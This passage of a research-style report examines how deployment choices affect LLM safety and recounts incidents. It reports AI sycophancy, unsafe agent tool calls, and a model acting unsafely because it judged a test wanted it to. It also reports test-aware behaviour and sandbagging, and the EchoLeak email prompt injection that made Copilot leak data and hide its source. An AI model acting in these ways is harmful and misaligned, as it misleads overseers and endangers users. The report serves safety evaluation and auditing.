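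The researchers calculated the two scores differently. With the text, they ran each case twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the text, there was only one answer per case. Two answers give a model two chances to fail, so the score would drop even if the text had no effect. If the two answers were independent, the expected score would be the square of the score without the text.

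| Model | Instruction alone | Expected from the counting rule | Measured with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 52.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

Two answers to the same request are probably alike more often than they would be if they were independent, so the counting rule likely explains less of the drop than the middle column suggests. It could still account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop, but less than a third of Llama's.

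Another weakness of the comparison is that some instructions ask the model to summarise or rewrite the text, which a model that hasn't received the text can hardly do even if it is willing. Lu and colleagues also report more unsafe answers when the text is relevant to the instruction and when the input is longer. But the results with random documents in *RAG-Safety-Bench* suggest that length alone does little harm, at least at the lengths a document search produces.

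A separate paper, also called *LongSafety* (2024), fine-tuned models on safety examples with long inputs, which made them safer with both long and short inputs. Combining short safety examples with ordinary long texts did not produce the same improvement, so developers apparently have to train on safety examples that have long inputs.

An easier option is to add a safety instruction to the system prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tried this with requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long input. The instruction made all three models tested safer but did not reliably solve the problem, and its effect on harmless requests varied between models.

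These results don't show how refusals change over a long conversation. A conversation also fills the input with text, but much of that text is the model's own earlier answers, and a user can build each request on the last one. In the 54-page session about biological materials that GNET described, each request seemed reasonable because of a gradual build-up that a single long document doesn't reproduce.

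### Writing a system prompt

A system prompt can change how readily a model refuses, although it doesn't change the weights and so can't erase safety training. A model might refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it now refuses more of everything. A builder who tests only harmful requests can't tell which has happened.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

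d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A higher c means the model has a higher threshold for refusing any request.

Thirteen models received the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each prompt came in a vague form, an explicit form, and an explicit form with a default for doubtful cases. All 13 models were more reluctant to refuse under the prompts that favoured answering than under those that favoured refusing. The average c, which measures this reluctance, was 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing. The prompts had much less effect on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer.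 That depended mainly on the model.

More detailed instructions also mostly changed how readily the models refused. c fell from 0.506 with the vague prompts to 0.363 with the most specific ones, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. For a model with these average values, refusals of harmful requests would rise from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 with and without the claude.ai system prompt fit this pattern. If every response that didn't further the harm counts as a refusal, d′ is about 4.9 without the system prompt and 4.8 with it, while c falls from 0.67 to 0.21. On these numbers, the system prompt made the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although the two tests also differed in how often the model reasoned before responding.

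A builder who tells a model to answer directly whenever possible should therefore expect more harmful answers and fewer false refusals. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on who uses the product. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the study used a small model to classify the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. The study also counted offering a safe alternative to a harmful request as a failure to refuse. It included recent commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but gave each of them only 28 to 30 requests for this analysis.

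A system prompt can also be a weak remedy. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a prompt that guided a Qwen model towards refusing reduced its compliance with harmful requests framed as logical arguments only from 59.3% to 46.2%. A Qwen model trained to refuse in this way complied with only 9 of 22,971 reworded requests, and those answers were garbled or only partly translated. However, a low compliance rate means little without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests.

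### Giving the model tools

Safety training usually teaches a model to write refusals. An agent acts through tool calls, and the training does not necessarily carry over to them.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an early test by Kumar and colleagues in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but 74% of the time when the model controlled a web browser and received the harmful request directly. With several attack methods combined, they succeeded every time. The survey also describes a web agent, tested by Chiang and colleagues, that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the model alone had refused. Saha and colleagues found that attacks on agents that write software succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, as attacks on the model alone.

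Comparisons like these depend on what counts as a refusal. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to send a threatening email, and it replies that it has no way to send email. If the tester counts this as a refusal, the model looks safer in chat than it is, and adding an email tool seems to weaken its safety more than it really does. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only replies that decline because the request is harmful, and notes that its refusal rates for some models may depend on this choice.

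To find out why models made unsafe tool calls on many requests they had refused in chat, Gupta and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*) measured an internal signal that accompanies chat refusals. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. The weakened signal therefore explains at most part of the unsafe behavior.

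The obvious remedy is more training in written refusals, and *Before Retrieval Begins* tested it on models that can call a document search. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, there was evidence that the training also made the model search less often when given harmful requests, without affecting its searches on the harmless requests tested. Llama-3.2-3B searched less often on both kinds of request, and its search rate on harmless ones fell to 80.7%. The paper calls this a pilot, and each result comes from a single random seed. The seed made a large difference in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, so another run might turn out differently.

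The fixed rules that Cartagena and Teixeira placed outside the model don't depend on this kind of transfer. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that a filter can still catch harmful text, but a forbidden call may do irreversible damage as soon as the application carries it out.

### Testing the finished application

A builder who has made several of these changes can test the product as a whole instead of estimating each effect separately. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, does this.

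The method starts with a list of the organisation's risks. A maker of aircraft parts may worry far more about invented technical data than about hateful content, while the reverse may be true for the maker of a virtual companion. GovTech chose three groups: undesirable content such as hate and self-harm, specialised advice on law, money or medicine, and political content. It included political content because the public expects the civil service to be neutral. A chatbot that teaches biology would not be tested on medical advice, because it is supposed to discuss medical subjects.

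Testers then write prompts for each risk as real users would. GovTech's prompts include Singlish, the local form of English, and its definition of hateful content follows the characteristics that Singapore law protects. Some prompts are plain requests, and others put the same request inside a known jailbreak template. A program sends all of them to the application through a single interface, so the system prompt, document search and filters operate as they would for a user. The program needs no information about these parts.

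A general guard model might rate a kind and sensible reply about self-harm as safe, even if it came from a refund chatbot whose company wants it to leave such conversations to others. Goh and colleagues therefore treat a refusal as the safe response in such cases. The safety score is the share of prompts that received a safe response. The researchers advise organisations to check the judgments against human ratings and to decide for themselves what score is good enough.

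GovTech tried the method on two public-facing chatbots before their release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more made by applying attack templates to the basic ones. The chatbots responded quite differently because of their configurations and purposes. A language model judged refusals most effectively because it could recognise the different ways the two chatbots declined. The tests also revealed risks that the teams could address before release. The paper shows that the method is practical, but it publishes no safety scores, so readers cannot tell how either chatbot compared with its underlying model.

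Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk and that a poor one doesn't rule out release, since a login requirement may deter many attackers. They also note that the score doesn't measure usefulness. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results make this a serious gap, because a team could improve its score just by writing a stricter system prompt. Adding harmless prompts to the test would reveal any resulting loss of usefulness.

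The method would miss two other kinds of failure. It judges only written answers, so it would not catch an agent that refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. It also uses fixed prompts instead of real users, so the score would not include the harm that could follow when someone asking for medical advice leaves out a symptom or misreads a correct answer.

### Single changes and small models

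Most experiments on individual changes leave out the rest of the application. A real product may combine a fine-tuned model with retrieved documents, tools and a system prompt, and their effects may not be additive. A safety instruction might offset part of the damage from retrieval, or lose its effect when thousands of words of documents follow it. The retrieval studies also tested models without filters, so they can't show how many of the additional harmful answers would have reached a user.

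Many of the models tested are small or old, partly because companies restrict how customers use their models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the terms of service. The results may therefore overstate the damage in the best products, since some commercial models held up well. Adding safe documents raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers only from 0.3% to 0.7%. But it raised GPT-4o's from 3.6% to 11.4%, so a builder can't assume that a commercial model will stay safe.

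The evidence about tools applies best to recent models, because Cartagena and Teixeira tested leading models in early 2026 and found that every one showed a mismatch between its text and its tool calls.

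## Tests and audits of systems in use

In the experiments on fine-tuning, documents and tools, researchers changed one part of a system and controlled the rest. Someone testing a commercial service controls only what she sends it, and the operator may change the system between questions. Before she can apply a developer's published safety results to the service, she needs to know whether the developer tested the version she is using.

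### Matching a safety report to a running service

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports a review of public documents from seven model developers and six hosting companies. The researchers looked for three pieces of information:

- the exact version that the developer evaluated
- an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that is answering now
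- an account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or limit what the old results cover

None of the 13 companies published all three of these details: which version it tested for its safety report, which version its API is running, and when it tests again. If the report gives only a product name, readers can't tell which of several versions earned the scores. If the API doesn't identify the version in use, they can't tell whether it is the one in the report. If the company doesn't explain when it tests again, they can't tell whether the scores still apply after it replaces a filter.

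*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a closely related audit, gives more detail on where the connection breaks. It scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Document a way to keep using one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
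| List which version each general name now points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1 of 9 |
| Let outsiders match an API response to a safety report | 0 of 9 |
| Tie the content policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

The companies publish safety evaluations, but outsiders can't connect them to the service. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced which scores. Anthropic came closest to naming what it tested, writing that it had evaluated the released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, some without safeguards, so they don't describe the product.

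The model behind a general name can change many times. DeepSeek ran ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months, though it recorded them in its release notes, so customers could at least find out. Hosts also differ in how they filter a model and how long they offer it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Amazon's listing for Claude 3 Haiku ended 143 days after Anthropic retired the model from its own API.

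One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring them. The scores measure only what the public can find out, so a zero doesn't mean that a company secretly swapped its model or skipped its tests.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, gives each deployment an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that she is using the same one. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log changes to system prompts, filters, document search and routing within a fixed period, update their documentation when behaviour drifts past a set threshold, and repeat safety evaluations after a large change in abilities or refusals. Companies worried about helping attackers could publish a dated entry saying only that a filter had changed, which would reveal little but still warn customers that older results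 may not apply.

### Differences without a known cause

The ICML researchers also ran four small experiments, or probes, on services in use.

Some replies neither refuse a risky request nor fulfil it, such as a helpline number given in reply to a question about self-harm. A judge that checks only for refusals would count these replies as failures.

In one probe, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different hosts. Within a single service, behaviour also varied with the language of the request, so a good result in English may not hold in other languages. Repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness from the replies, showed that behaviour can also change over time. The probes are offered as illustrations, not as estimates of how common such differences are.

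An outside tester cannot determine the cause of any of these differences from the replies alone. When two hosts run the same published weights but give different answers, one may have added a filter or its own system prompt. It may also have stored the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run and can alter its output.

The hardware and software that run a model can affect its output even when the model and its safeguards are unchanged. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly samples a service's output and raises an alarm when the distribution shifts. In November 2025, it found Kimi K2 completely stable on the servers of its developer, Moonshot, but nearly every check of the same model at another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm. The following month, the monitor flagged a change at a third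 host, Parasail. It could not identify the cause, but Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider.

Some of the variation comes from other customers' requests. A server usually processes several people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can slightly affect the calculations, so a model may answer the same question differently at a busy time of day. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) measured this kind of instability in four commercial models. Each received the same 100 ranking tasks in ten sessions over two days, in requests that were identical apart from the model's name and address. The best model scored 0.879 for repeatability, below the 0.95 that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for stability. Ranking tasks are not safety tests, so the score doesn't show how often a refusal would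 turn into an answer. But testers need to measure how much a service varies within a day before they can tell whether it has changed since last month.

Sometimes a model's behaviour changes a lot and the cause is only partly visible. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that a command shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model in August 2026, but lengthened the reasoning in September under the same model name. On 19 September, DeepSeek redirected the API address to a newer model without notice. The researchers noticed because the name in the API's responses had changed, and they had to leave a repeat experiment out of their analysis.

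*The name is not the model* documents a case in which one model name led to two serving routes with different refusals. Whether a request was refused depended on the service around the model, so confirming that both routes used the same weights would not have revealed the cause. The evidence comes from one model name, one routing company and 100 trials, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often.

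### Election questions through the API

Testers often use the API because a program can send thousands of questions through it. Developers can then object that the public doesn't use the API. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

In early 2024, the projects brought together more than 40 people, including election officials, AI researchers and journalists, to judge how five models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral) answered 26 questions that voters might ask. The participants rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to the projects' report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024). For example, Nevada lets people register on election day, but four of the five models wrongly answered that registration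 closed weeks earlier.

Meta told the Associated Press that the results were "meaningless" because they did not reflect what people experience when they use a chatbot. Llama 2 was a model for developers, and Meta's consumer assistant had its own instructions for election questions.

This is a fair objection to a claim about Meta's assistant, because a consumer chatbot may be instructed to send users who ask about voting to an official website, and the bare model is not. But the API is also a product that other companies build on, and a small business that adds a chatbot to its website may include no instructions about elections. The API's answers are a better guide to what that business's customers would see than the answers from Meta's assistant.

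Both sides can therefore be right about different applications. The test provides evidence about what a builder starts with, but little evidence about any particular finished application. The developers' reply also doesn't show that their own chatbots answered well. To show that, they would have to ask the chatbots the same questions and publish the results, much as Anthropic later did when it tested Claude Opus 5 with and without its consumer system prompt.

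An outsider could also type the 26 questions into a chat window, but the comparison would be hard to interpret. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both an API and a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated model version its chatbot used. If the chatbot did better, the reason might be its system prompt, a filter, a web search or a newer model, so a builder who wanted the same improvement wouldn't know what to copy.

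### Tests with people and real applications

A list of prompts, whether sent through an API or typed into a chat window, contains only questions that somebody thought to ask. NIST designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to find out what happens when other people use the system. Its pilot combined three kinds of test. In model testing, testers used prepared prompts to check whether an application did what its builder claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task.

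NIST chose harmless tasks for the pilot. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, another planned meals, and a third gave travel advice. Suppose a tester uses a prepared prompt to ask the television assistant how a series ends, and it declines. A red teamer might still get the ending by pretending to be the scriptwriter. An ordinary viewer might ask whether a character is worth getting attached to, and the assistant might tell her that he dies in the next episode. She wasn't trying to break the assistant, and whoever wrote the prepared prompts may never have thought of her question.

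The three kinds of test measure different things, so an application could do well on two and badly on the third. The testing is expensive mostly because it needs people. NIST needed volunteers to hold the conversations and report on their experience, and trained assessors to label what happened. A field test also needs new conversations whenever the application changes, whereas a benchmark with an automatic judge can be rerun overnight. Spoiling a plot is a small harm, so the pilot is better evidence about this way of testing than about the safety of medical or financial applications.

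Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested real applications. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The applications came from fields such as healthcare and finance, and each pair had to decide which risks mattered for its application. For example, a summary of a patient's records can be polite and harmless by any general benchmark but still leave out a finding that the doctor needs.

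The testers found that ready-made data rarely suited the application, so they had to write or generate test cases, often with help from people who knew the work. They also learned to look at the steps inside an application, because testing only the final answer shows that something failed but not what to repair. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer because its document search returned the wrong file.

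Fitting a test to one application makes it much more informative for the organisation that pays for it, but less useful for comparing products. A hospital's test of its record summaries and a bank's test of its customer assistant use different questions and standards for a correct answer, so their scores are not comparable. Testers also need the organisation to give them access to its system, which a customer or journalist usually cannot demand.

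### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an ordinary product, a model may recognise that it is being tested, even when the test is realistic. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The usual fear is that a model will behave well during the test and worse afterwards, as the evolving computer organisms in Ofria's simulation did.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. A developer who relied on the test would have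 thought the models less safe than they were.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Depending on the model, it mentioned testing in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Identifying the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognising the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the purpose as resisting prompt injection. If the warning appeared in material the model was reading, a model on guard against injected instructions would ignore it, which could explain the lower rate.

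The figures don't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures. Some warnings may have looked more like attacks, which would make both a wrong guess and a failure more likely. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The figures for real use show that models sometimes mistake a customer's work for a test. If a wrong guess about the test's purpose does change behaviour, it can do so in the product as well.

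*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, suggests the opposite. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. If that pattern held in general, simulations would make robots look safer than they are. But *SayDo* compared test episodes with one another, not with records of real robots, so it is weaker evidence about deployment than the Codex comparison.

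In one episode, a model wrote that refusing was perhaps the correct response but that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and then poured. Recognising a test evidently doesn't always change a model's behaviour in the same direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports this with eight experiments on 37 open models, in which the ability to detect a test often didn't match the tendency to behave differently in one. Testers therefore can't use how often a model recognises the test to correct its safety score.

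The count of tests a model recognises may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company is also concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer could then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

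One remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the opening parts of past conversations with OpenAI's products, had a new model write the next reply, and looked for unwanted behaviour. Models showed far fewer signs of recognising a test than in traditional evaluations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their predictions with what happened after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

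The method is harder to apply to agents, which need files, websites and programs that respond to their actions. Another model can make up those responses, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that small inconsistencies in them can reveal that the setting is artificial. Stronger models notice more of these inconsistencies, so a test that seems real to current models may not convince the next generation. Because the simulation starts from conversations with an older model, it also can't fully cover what people will ask once they discover what the new one can do.

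### Who can look at the records

Only the operator has the records that these comparisons require. Those records include failures that no tester had imagined, and OpenAI has used some of these failures to write new tests. OpenAI reports that when its models improved on tests built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use.

Records alone are poor evidence about causes. If harmful answers become rarer in the week after a company installs a filter, the filter may have worked, or a group of attackers may have moved to another service. The company could find out which by sending a random share of its traffic through the old configuration, if this didn't expose users to serious danger, but an outsider can't run that test.

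Public conversations can partly substitute for a company's own usage records. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots, and had five of its models write new final replies. It then compared how often 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour appeared with its best estimates from its own products. The company cautions that people use AI differently now, so tests on older conversations may miss current failures. Outsiders could run the same procedure on a company's models, but without the company's records they couldn't check whether the results matched real use.

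Even a large collection of conversations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 conversations will contain no example of it (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

Contracts can stop outsiders from gathering their own evidence. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict independent benchmarking. Of those six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly in its terms. The other five forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products, and a company could stretch that ban to cover safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

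Inviting assessors into the company would solve more of the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers may show on-site assessors material that they would not send to an outside laboratory, and that these assessors could see whether staff follow the written safety policy. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

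OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less access than employees, although Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September that their access would be equal. An assessor who can see only the company's evaluations can judge whether they are well made, but needs records of real use to find out whether they predict what happens to users.

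## Incidents in deployed products

Outsiders seldom see a company's records of real use, but after a public failure the company sometimes explains what happened. These explanations cover things that experiments leave out, such as a faulty code change or a decision to release a model despite doubts. But the company that made the mistake usually writes them, and few outsiders can check them.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

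In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. OpenAI ran fixed sets of prompts to measure the model's abilities and personality, and ran safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it.

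OpenAI's fixed tests of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions outweighed the numbers, and it released the update.

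The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the model. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the fault to the model's weights. The model was trained partly with reward signals, which score its responses so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

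The user trial was poorly suited to catching this because thumbs-up ratings were also one of its measures, and a model trained to win approval will tend to score well on them.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release. For the next generation of models, it used a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy in real traffic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, compared with the most recent GPT-4o. It also notes that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does.

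Willison (2025), a software developer, found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to repeat the training, leaving out one change at a time, and it reported no such experiment.

### Grok's extremist posts

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed the problem to a change in the code around the model. If that is right, earlier tests of the model could not have caught it, because the change was made later.

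According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code that Grok depended on brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of these instructions. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep the exchange engaging. An instruction to reflect a post's tone is harmless when the post is about football but dangerous when it is extremist. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

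The Decoder reported that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and other explanations were already circulating. Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which would make manipulation by users part of the cause. Before xAI gave its explanation, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an instruction xAI had openly added over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She thought Grok's training had probably contributed as well.

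The instructions can't be the whole cause. None of the quoted lines is an instruction to be antisemitic, so a model with stronger safety training might have been blunt without being hateful. To find out how much the weights contributed, someone would need to give several models the same instructions and the same posts, then compare the replies. Removing the instructions could stop the hateful posts even if the model remained just as easy to push toward writing them, so the repair doesn't settle the question.

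### A data leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It can search a user's emails and files, like the imaginary accountant's mail assistant. Microsoft had added protections meant to limit users to their own files. Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security firm Aim Security, said Microsoft had tried to block this type of attack at several points (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

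Gruss and his colleagues spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. In January 2025, they found that an outsider could make Copilot expose internal information by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

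Copilot had permission to read the user's files, so a check on permissions alone would have found nothing wrong. The failure came from the data, because a stranger's text could influence what Copilot did with that permission. Gruss blames a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted material together. His firm sells protection against such attacks and so benefits if companies think the problem is widespread, but the experiments on prompt injection support his general point.

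Microsoft needed five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished before Aim published its findings in June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record of the flaw, classes Copilot as a service that runs only on the provider's computers, which is why customers had nothing to install. Microsoft did not explain in its statement what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it retrained the model, added a filter or restricted what Copilot could do with outside material.

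Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers, so EchoLeak is a proven way to steal data but is not known to have been used for theft. Microsoft's statement relies on its own records, and customers would have struggled to check it because, according to Gruss, the attack also made Copilot hide where the instructions came from.

In May 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice of another flaw that could expose information through Copilot. The notice doesn't prove that the 2025 repair failed, because the two flaws could have had different causes.

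### Long conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, their complaint states that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o handled self-harm content correctly in 100% of single-prompt tests but only 73.5% of tests with several rounds of conversation.

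Conversation length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI introduced the longer test because its models scored almost perfectly on the older one, and it made the new test harder in other ways too. But whatever caused the lower score, the 100% was no guide to how the model would behave over months of use.

Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes offered Raine crisis resources but often did not, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation service rated the last image he uploaded as having a 0% self-harm risk, although the earlier conversations contained months of warning signs.

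OpenAI disputes that its product caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

However, OpenAI has acknowledged the general weakness. On 26 August, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated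 its severity. The statement refers to recent cases without naming any, so it isn't an admission about Raine.

By OpenAI's own account, both the weights and the filters were therefore at fault. The 377 messages raise a separate question about monitoring, because identifying a message protects nobody unless it leads to action. At the time, OpenAI said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to harm others. It described no equivalent process for users at risk of harming themselves, and said that it did not refer those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

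The repairs took many months and involved most of the application. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI also announced parental controls, including one that would notify parents if the system detected that their child was in acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the switch between models was temporary and happened message by message.

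On 3 October, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a retrained version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses without prohibited content on deliberately difficult cases:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
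| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI launched the August version before the tests for delusions and emotional reliance existed. When the company later ran the tests on that version, it failed nearly three-quarters of the cases in one of them. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

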